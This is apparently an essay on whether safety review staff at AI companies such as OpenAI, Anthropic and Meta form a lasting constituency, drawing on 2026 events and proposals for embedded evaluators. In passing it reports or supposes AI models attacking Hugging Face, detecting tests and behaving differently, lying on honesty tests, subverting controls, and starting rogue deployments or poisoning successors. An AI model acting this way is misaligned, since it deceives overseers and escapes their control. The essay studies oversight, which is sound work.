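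OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It had also lost some of the people who knew the method. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed had co-led its safety case programme.

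Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows of a leader using the veto against colleagues who wanted to proceed. Such a veto would be the clearest evidence OpenAI's procedures could produce on the cost test, particularly if the leader who used it still had the job a year later.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gave most of its review duties to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure that the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate for its abilities. The officer also handled employees' reports of possible breaches and told the board about serious ones.

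That is more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But since October 2024 the officer has been Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also the company's chief science officer, so the reviewer was one of the most senior people responsible for the work under review. The FBI supervisors who approved their own investigations had the same conflict of interest. Kaplan's seniority did at least make him hard to intimidate and give him access to the chief executive.

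The policy had some effect on the company's work. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. A company looking for excuses would have used that uncertainty to justify not applying them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Explaining the change, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Finding a dangerous ability could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. He did not think that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

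Karnofsky is well placed to know, but insiders are unreliable on questions like this. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments badly underestimated their own bias. An evaluator at Anthropic could have made a series of defensible judgements, each leaning slightly towards letting training continue, and sincerely found none of them unreasonable.

If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a strict mandate can damage the review it requires, because everybody hopes the evaluators won't reach a finding that would stop the whole company. Removing the automatic pause should make it easier for evaluators to report honestly, but it also removes managers' main reason to worry about the findings. Taylor's environmental analysts had influence because a bad statement could land the agency in court, so an evaluator whose finding leads only to a discussion has less to bargain with. Which effect is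 larger probably depends on whether anyone outside the company reads the findings and can act on them.

SB 53 didn't prevent the change. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, which listed tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could revise. Gallagher is a critic of the industry, and a cautious lawyer at any company would have advised something similar. Still, the commitment that mattered most to reviewers had no legal force when Anthropic withdrew it.

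This case should provide the best evidence about a constituency, because a company weakened its own mandate and the reviewers stayed in their jobs. But the public evidence is mostly the reasoning of people who supported the change. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". When the person responsible for upholding a policy defends weakening it, the norm may have given way to commercial pressure. Kaplan and Karnofsky may also hold the norm as strongly as ever and think that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. Their statements fit both explanations. The norm test therefore has a partial answer for two senior people and none for the staff who run the evaluations. Public sources don't show whether any of those staff objected or what consequences they faced if they did.

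### Meta's privacy reviewers

Meta has the longest record because a regulator imposed one of its review duties before the current AI laws. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook, now Meta, $5 billion for privacy violations. The accompanying order, which a court approved in 2020, requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document the result. An outside assessor checks the programme every two years.

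The order also protects the compliance officers who run the programme. Only an independent committee of the board can remove them, not the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On paper, they have more protection than the inspectors general had, and few reviewers anywhere have had better.

The reviewers below those officers had no such protection. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Previously, product teams had needed approval from human assessors to launch a change. They would instead fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new or complicated ones. But NPR's documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety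 and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff it needed fewer people because of the automation.

No one has shown that Meta broke the order by doing this, since the order requires a review but doesn't specify how many people must take part. A mandate for a procedure can thus stay in force after most of the staff who carry it out are gone. This matters more at AI companies than it did at banks or in the armed forces, because AI companies can automate the work more easily. OpenAI's August post already describes automated investigators that examine suspicious behaviour by its models, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Software can apply a rule continuously and may well catch more errors than the FBI's supervisors did, but it replaces employees who could take a job elsewhere and talk to a senator, or warn a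 new colleague about what happened last time.

Automation might also help the reviewers who remain. The chairs of bank risk committees complained that routine compliance left them too little time for other questions, and a smaller group that sees only difficult cases could have more influence than a large one that approves minor design changes. That depends on who decides which cases are difficult. Meta's process starts with the product team's own answers. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy.

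Krieger's former team looked for possible harms in new products. No regulator required it, and Meta disbanded it in 2022. The privacy programme has lasted longer, though in a reduced form. The record thus shows that a regulator's order can keep a review process going while its staff shrinks. There is very little evidence about what the reviewers believed, beyond the remarks of a few who left, and almost none about whether those still employed risked anything to resist the cuts.

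### Google DeepMind and xAI

The evidence on Google DeepMind is about a promise to run tests and includes little about the people who run them. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first replied that the existing ones applied, then added that further tests had shown the update was safe to release. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. This led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

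Google's reviewers may have done thorough work that the spokesperson didn't know about, or they may have seen the model too late to matter. No reviewer appears in the episode, so it can't be used to apply any of the three tests to Google.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. One week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said that the threshold did not apply to models designed for coding. There is no public record of an objection from anyone at xAI whose job was to raise one.

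## Who led the AI employee campaigns of 2026

Many employees at other AI companies objected in public during 2026. They signed petitions and posted warnings online, and one researcher's resignation set off a wider argument about whether AI might kill everyone. These companies evidently employed people who would press for safety, but many of the most prominent campaigners ran the research that review staff are supposed to check, so review procedures aren't an obvious source of their views.

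### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

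The signers of the open letter weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that a person could sign while thinking a slowdown was premature. He admired the wording for being about as strong as it could be without losing signers. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, thought it was "softpedaling". He thought a phrase like "emerging risks" let the public think of hacking while the signers thought of extinction.

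The list kept growing after the launch, and Korbak and colleagues wrote in October that 394 OpenAI employees had signed.

Signing carried little risk at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signers, because both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the original signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some must have expected trouble, though others may just have disliked publicity.

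Earlier letters without company approval drew far fewer signers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism, The Hill reported. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six signers on Anthropic's staff, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them company leaders. Those signatures are better evidence on the cost test than the thousand that followed in July.

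### What the signers did for a living

*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the July letter's public list of signers, saved on the day the list appeared. The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Signers could give a job title, and about 18 of those from OpenAI gave one that mentions safety, alignment or preparedness.

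That figure is a poor count of review staff. It includes a recruiter, two product managers and several safety researchers who may never review a decision. It also leaves people out, because most OpenAI signers gave no title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which covers almost any technical employee. The three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn all signed with no title or with that one.

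Safety staff at OpenAI were probably more likely than other employees to sign, although the number of safety staff isn't public. A tally that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn profiles, put OpenAI's workforce at about 10,500. The 18 signers with safety titles were 5.5 per cent of OpenAI's signers, so they were over-represented unless more than about 570 employees had similar jobs, which would be a very large safety department. Even an exact count couldn't show whether people already inclined to sign chose safety work or whether the work made them more inclined to sign. A before-and-after comparison could, but it is missing.

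At Meta, at least nine of the 62 signers gave job titles in safety, alignment, preparedness or risk evaluation. This is a much larger share than at OpenAI, and might mean concern at Meta was more concentrated in the safety teams. But Meta's signers also tended to give fuller titles, which could account for much of the difference.

The list identifies line managers more clearly. The signatories include Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the person leading its pretraining systems, as well as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Line managers may be the most valuable supporters, as in Kalev and Dobbin's research, but signing a request to Washington doesn't commit them to delaying anything.

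Seventy signers left public comments, and a few linked their views to their work. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that even after three years of evaluating what AI could do, the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". Micah Carroll, who worked on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, worried that new models arrived every couple of weeks and that safeguards might not keep up. Carroll went further than the letter, writing that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. These remarks fit the theory that people who test models learn things that alarm them. However, a Google DeepMind signer whom Mowshowitz quotes described choosing a career in AI safety because advanced AI could go very badly. By that account, the signer was selected into safety work by an existing concern.

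### Researchers whom companies can't easily replace

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, Axios, 2 October 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and shape company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

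Curi says this is because such researchers are extremely scarce. Competition for them has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives must embrace safety and regulation to keep these researchers.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast it is advancing. The researchers' influence is hard to separate from the effect of the technology itself, because the same advances could alarm researchers and executives at the same time. Executives were also responding to a political backlash, and some had decided to influence regulation that they now considered inevitable. The researchers have reason to exaggerate their influence, and the company has reason to play it down. The best evidence that they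 had some is a complaint from a source close to the Trump administration that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

Bargaining power explains why these researchers could speak freely and why executives listened, but not why the researchers cared about safety. Employees have this power when their departure would slow model development, whereas a company that loses a stubborn reviewer might release its next model sooner. If the signers of the July letter were right that companies may soon automate AI research, companies will need their star researchers less, and those researchers could lose their influence just when the danger is greatest.

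### A resignation at Anthropic

In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that the leading AI companies were playing with people's lives by racing to build ever more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Several colleagues still at Anthropic then endorsed his concerns, Curi reports.

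Coxon gave up his job, a sacrifice Eugene Fidell had expected of at least one military lawyer in 2003. His colleagues risked less, but they matter more to whether a constituency survives because they stayed. Their risk may have been small, since Amodei published an essay that month calling on the industry to slow down. Coxon had signed the July letter without a job title, and the reports describe him only as a researcher, so no public information connects his views to review work.

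In November, Axios reported on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the New Voice of Ukraine's summary, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, rank-and-file researchers disagreed with executives about how fast to go and whether people could stay in control. Some staff feared that unreleased models, which are usually more capable than public ones, were becoming too powerful to use safely, and some wanted to pause training immediately. Others were convinced that humans could keep control.

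One reason for the doubts was that models can increasingly detect a test and behave differently during it. This objection applies to the review procedure itself, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group starts from test results, and a good score won't reassure someone who thinks the model detected the test. Staff who raise it are asking for more than the procedure requires, which counts in their favour on the norm test. The summary doesn't give the interviewees' jobs, so they may have been the people who run the tests or engineers who had only heard about the problem.

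### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked for an independent audit of the incident. Wang, a programme manager, had co-led the safety cases programme.

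OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and had broken "the trust essential to our work". The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A spokesperson later described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, quotes an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three employees' work and denied any retaliation, writing "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

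On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In it and in separate posts, they described three different disputes:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while he was doing it.
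- Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to human monitoring. The letter says that he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his own managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

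All three also denied being the source of an article in The Information about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. They argued the leak had undermined their own work. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Their accounts might mean that one investigation turned up several real breaches, or that OpenAI had decided to remove them and looked for reasons. No outside body is known to have tested either side's account. All three had posted about the dangers of AI in September, which makes the timing look suspicious. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10 per cent. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. But other employees were making similar statements, and hundreds had signed the July letter, so public criticism alone doesn't explain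 why OpenAI chose these three. Korbak and Balesni probably stood out because of how closely they worked with outsiders on sensitive matters.

OpenAI had taken similar action in 2024, when it fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with were now afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three are not neutral, but staff who can't tell which rule their colleagues broke have reason to be careful.

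They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Clear rules would have helped whichever side was right, because either Korbak would have known what he could tell METR or OpenAI could have cited the rule he had ignored.

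The dismissed employees soon had some outside backing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on 31 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on model development until independent oversight existed. They could embarrass the company but had no power to compel it to act.

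### Safety work as a platform

The three employees' jobs gave them much that was useful for advocacy. Korbak and Balesni learned how the Hugging Face attack had happened, and they had regular contact with outside experts. According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing", which became the central idea of a petition with more than a thousand signers. Most of the signers probably never worked on a safety case. The three wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". The hopeful theory of review would predict this movement of information from a few specialists to many colleagues.

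The same access made safety staff vulnerable. They handle some of a company's most sensitive information and often need to discuss it with outsiders, so they can easily break a confidentiality rule, and a hostile manager can easily claim that they did. An engineer who signs a petition runs much less of this risk. Working on safety may therefore make people better-informed advocates but also easier to dismiss.

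These three seem to have held their convictions before they joined OpenAI. Korbak had written a doctorate on aligning language models and worked on the subject at Anthropic. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. The three had also started a position paper on monitoring models' reasoning before they joined, and Balesni was pursuing that cause when OpenAI dismissed him. OpenAI hired people who already held the norm and gave them jobs in which they could act on it, much as the Forest Service did with the environmental analysts Taylor described.

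Three cases are too few to show how common this is. The public knows about these people because OpenAI fired them, and colleagues who did the same work and grew less worried, or stayed worried and kept quiet, don't appear in the news. Evidence of socialisation at OpenAI would have to come from engineers who had no particular interest in safety, moved into review work and then came to care about it, and none of the three fits that description.

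### What else could explain the campaigns

Many of these employees pass the norm test, since no procedure required them to post warnings or call for a slowdown. Coxon clearly passes the cost test, while most of the July signers risked very little. The three dismissed employees disagree with OpenAI about whether they lost their jobs for pressing their case. It's too early to apply the survival test. In September employees warned about extinction under their own names. People were still talking in November, but Axios identified its sources only as "people familiar with internal discussions", which could be a sign of fear or just the usual way to report confidential matters.

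The companies' origins could explain much of this even if review procedures had no effect. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI's leaders were putting commercial growth above safety. In the tally that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the July letter, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, because it seems to be the number of signers from all of Google divided by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, although it too had a written safety policy. This ranking fits the companies' founding cultures well, but it also fits the attitudes of their current leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, for instance, had signed the letter. Culture also works largely through hiring, since a company known for its concern about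 AI attracts people who share that concern.

Employees at these companies also organise over issues largely unrelated to safety reviews. In another 2026 campaign, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees who are used to arguing with their employer and are hard to replace may argue about safety whether or not the company has a review board.

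None of these long-standing conditions easily explains why only 15 employees of the three leading companies signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, but more than a thousand signed the letter nine months later. The later letter was milder and had the companies' approval. CNN noted that it also came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Rapid progress was also frightening people. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signer, used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder.

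Alarming incidents and review work partly overlap as explanations. Employees can react to an incident only if somebody finds out what happened and tells them, and Korbak and colleagues believe the Hugging Face investigation helped alert the world. A review procedure could therefore build a constituency among the engineers who read the findings, even if the reviewers already held their views when they were hired. Counting how many review staff signed a petition would miss that effect.

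## How far the evidence carries over to AI companies

The employee campaigns are only months old, whereas the records of military lawyers, inspectors general and bank risk officers go back decades. How far those records apply to AI companies depends on how similar the jobs are. The table compares the jobs on seven conditions that could help or hinder a lasting constituency. The last column describes a typical reviewer at a large American developer in late 2026, though companies differ.

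| Condition | Military lawyers | Inspectors general | Bank risk officers | AI review staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from dismissal | Some security as officers, but the defence secretary can replace their leaders | Congress must get notice and reasons, a rule the president ignored in 2025 | Usually only what the bank's own rules provide | Very little, apart from whistleblower laws |
| Licence or professional code | Law licence | Audit and investigation standards, but no licence | Voluntary certificates | None |
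| Separate career ladder | Own corps, up to general | Own offices, under an appointed head | Own department, up to chief risk officer | Little sign of one |
| Outside body that acts on their reports | Congress, occasionally | Congress and prosecutors | Bank supervisors | State and EU authorities, for some reports |
| Agreed standards | Treaties and manuals, with disputed gaps | Government auditing standards | Capital rules, but a flexible idea of good risk management | Mostly the company's own |
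| Pay tied to the employer's value | No | No | Often, through bonuses and shares | Usually, through shares |
| Similar work elsewhere | Civilian law, but no other armed force | Other inspectors' offices and audit firms | Other banks | A few developers and small evaluators, plus plenty of other AI work |

### What the differences imply

An AI company can usually dismiss a reviewer without telling any outsider why, which makes a lasting safety constituency less likely. Inspectors general lost their jobs in 2025 despite their legal protection, so AI reviewers are at less of a disadvantage than they seem to be. But the public knew about those dismissals, and it may never learn that an AI company has dismissed a reviewer.

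A military lawyer who gives dishonest advice can lose a licence that the Pentagon doesn't control, so the lawyer has a reason to refuse beyond personal opinion. AI reviewers have nothing like this. That also makes a lasting safety constituency less likely at AI companies, though only moderately, because professions can pass on bad habits too. Bank risk officers seem to have learned some of their bad habits from their profession.

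The lack of a career ladder probably does more damage. OpenAI's head of research and safety answers to the chief research officer, so a reviewer who wants promotion has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the research division. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, adds that yearly rotation on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes it hard to build institutional memory. That makes the group itself less likely to last.

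Bank supervisors can read a risk officer's reports and order the bank to act. California receives reports of serious AI incidents, but no authority routinely receives the objections that managers overrule. For now, this gap makes a lasting safety constituency less likely to form inside AI developers, though it may be the easiest condition for legislators to change.

Without agreed standards, a dispute between a reviewer and a manager is one opinion against another, and the manager usually outranks the reviewer. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wants outside safety assessors to use. They include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That request is reasonable, but the company under review wrote the list. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions evaluators work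 under. It's a useful start, but reviewers also need agreement on how safe a model has to be.

Pay in shares can threaten a reviewer's independence because the reviewer may lose money if a launch is delayed, and would probably lose more if dismissed. In an invented example, a company has promised a reviewer $2 million in shares but will hand over half of them only if the reviewer stays two more years. A delay that cuts the company's value by 1 per cent costs the reviewer $20,000, while dismissal costs $1 million. Pay in shares therefore makes a constituency less likely, but a company could remove much of the problem by agreeing to give dismissed reviewers their remaining shares.

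Only the job market clearly favours AI reviewers. Their skills are scarce, so they can object knowing they could find other work if they lost their jobs. It's less certain that this makes a safety constituency last, because the people with the best offers can leave most easily, and many of those offers are for jobs building models.

### When software does the reviewing

AI companies can hand much of their review work to AI systems, as Meta has begun to do with privacy assessments. No earlier group of reviewers faced automation on a similar scale, so there is little historical evidence about its effects.

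Automation could seriously weaken a constituency just by reducing the number of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of being committed to the norm, independently of the others. An office of 40 will almost certainly contain a sizeable committed group. If software takes over nine-tenths of the work and the company cuts the office to four people, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at most one of them is committed, which is too few to form a constituency. A hostile executive could also replace all four in a week.

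Junior staff also learn the job by doing routine checks. If reviewers learn to take safety seriously from committed colleagues while doing this work, automating it removes both the work and most of the colleagues they would learn from. A company can also change what the software checks by editing the software's instructions, without persuading or dismissing anyone.

The case for automating review is still strong. AI agents act too quickly and too often for people to check everything they do, and a human reviewer who approves hundreds of forms a week isn't much of a safeguard. The danger to the constituency depends on whether the company keeps all 40 people to handle the difficult cases. Cutting the office would save money, and the automated checks may not get worse for some time.

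### Standards that expire

Models also change faster than a profession can agree on how to judge them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days. At that rate, more than six would come out while a committee spent two years settling a testing standard. Internal auditors, by contrast, have been developing their methods since the 1930s.

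Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly different audits go out of date. Tests of a model's behaviour go out of date soonest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Checks on the systems around the model, such as access controls and logs, stay useful for longer. Checks on governance stay useful longest, since companies don't often change who may overrule whom.

AI reviewers could therefore agree first on rules for how decisions are made, such as when reviewers must first see a model and whether managers must answer objections in writing. This is probably the most realistic way for them to develop a professional code within a few years. However, Gomez and colleagues also rate governance audits as the cheapest kind of audit and the least disruptive to launches, and a check that causes little disruption can easily become a formality.

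### Proposals for stronger review

An internal audit function reporting to the board would draw on an existing profession. Internal auditors work in listed companies, banks and public bodies, have their own standards, and can find similar work elsewhere. The proposal therefore improves several of the weak conditions. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, because few auditors understand advanced AI. But auditors mainly check whether controls work as the company says they do, so even an excellent auditor could confirm that a company is following its policy when the policy itself is reckless.

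Another proposal is a board that oversees internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models, often before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment inside the company or try to poison its successor, long before the public sees it. Customers and journalists can't see what happens at this stage, so reviewers have little outside backing. The board would give reviewers somewhere to object, but it wouldn't make them harder to dismiss or give them a profession. If its members were all executives waiting to use the model, it might achieve very little.

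Caputo would give safety teams some of the protections of independent government agencies. The board would ratify appointments, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for the work so that their salaries didn't depend on the company's growth. One model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms so that no president can quickly replace them all.

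These changes address dismissal and pay. Caputo accepts that they would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products. A bigger difficulty is that the protection depends on the board. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he had returned and the board was being replaced. Writing the protections into employment contracts would help, because a dismissed reviewer could then sue the company for money even if a new board took a different view of safety.

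Companies can also give specific people the authority to stop work, as OpenAI has done for training runs. Their objections then take effect immediately, but the other weaknesses matter more. Managers can ignore a reviewer who only gives advice, but to get past a veto they have to persuade or replace the person who holds it. Anyone with that authority therefore needs strong protection from dismissal.

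### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies bears most directly on outside backing. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Nine days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have the same access as company staff who do similar risk assessments.

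OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, but he welcomes the pilot as a whole because it is voluntary.

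Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which its staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI must approve the staff, decides whether to grant their requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce's staff can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

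Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI doesn't pay for the review but still chooses who gets access, whereas the reforms in the Gujarat pollution experiment took that choice away from the audited firms. Transluce also plans to return in early 2027 with broader access, which gives it some reason to be tactful in its first report.

The rules on talking to employees matter most for a safety constituency. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI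 formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Taylor's environmental analysts gained influence because outside groups could use what they wrote. An approved list of employees for assessors to speak to weakens that kind of alliance, because the employee with the most worrying information may not be on it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

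In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer was even narrower than the November announcement and too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to examine. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

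Later negotiations may widen the access, but the pilot so far meets few of the recommendations by Charnock and colleagues. It does show that outsiders can be freer than employees to discuss problems publicly. Apollo Research had secured OpenAI's agreement that it could publicly explain the limits on its work, which it regards as essential. An internal reviewer who posted the same complaint might have broken a confidentiality rule.

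### Objections and replies

Safety cases may become a formality. The team that writes one wants its training run to go ahead, and after fifty approvals everybody will know which phrases satisfy the reviewers. Requiring a dissent report helps, but dissent can become routine too. It would be better to let somebody with no stake in the run try to prove the safety case wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around this kind of test, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Companies could also publish how many safety cases reviewers send back, since many approvals with no rejections should make outsiders suspicious.

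A separate safety office may also let line managers stop worrying about risk, as may have happened in banks. The best remedy is to leave managers to prove safety themselves, as OpenAI's guidelines do, and to have the review office refuse to fix weak safety cases for them. This only partly solves the problem, because a manager whose case has passed will still feel reassured. But without a separate office, managers would be judging their own work, as the FBI supervisors did under the Woods Procedures.

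Where an outsider can repeat a check, outside enforcement makes internal advocates mostly unnecessary. The Gujarat auditors became more honest when their pay and supervision changed, apparently without any change in their values. For checks of this kind, a company would do better to pay for surprise inspections than to worry about what its reviewers believe.

Many checks on AI are harder to repeat, because outsiders have to know where to look. Apollo Research notes that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model. An outsider may never ask about an odd result in an abandoned training run unless an employee mentions it. Outside enforcement therefore still needs some insiders who care enough to speak up, though perhaps not many.

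### An illustration: a review office of 40

The company and numbers in this example are invented. The company has 3,000 employees, including 40 in a review office whose head reports to the chief executive and can take concerns to a board committee. It has agreed to give reviewers their remaining shares if it dismisses them. The office considers 600 decisions a year. Software clears 500, and people examine the other 100 and object to 30. Managers overrule eight of those objections.

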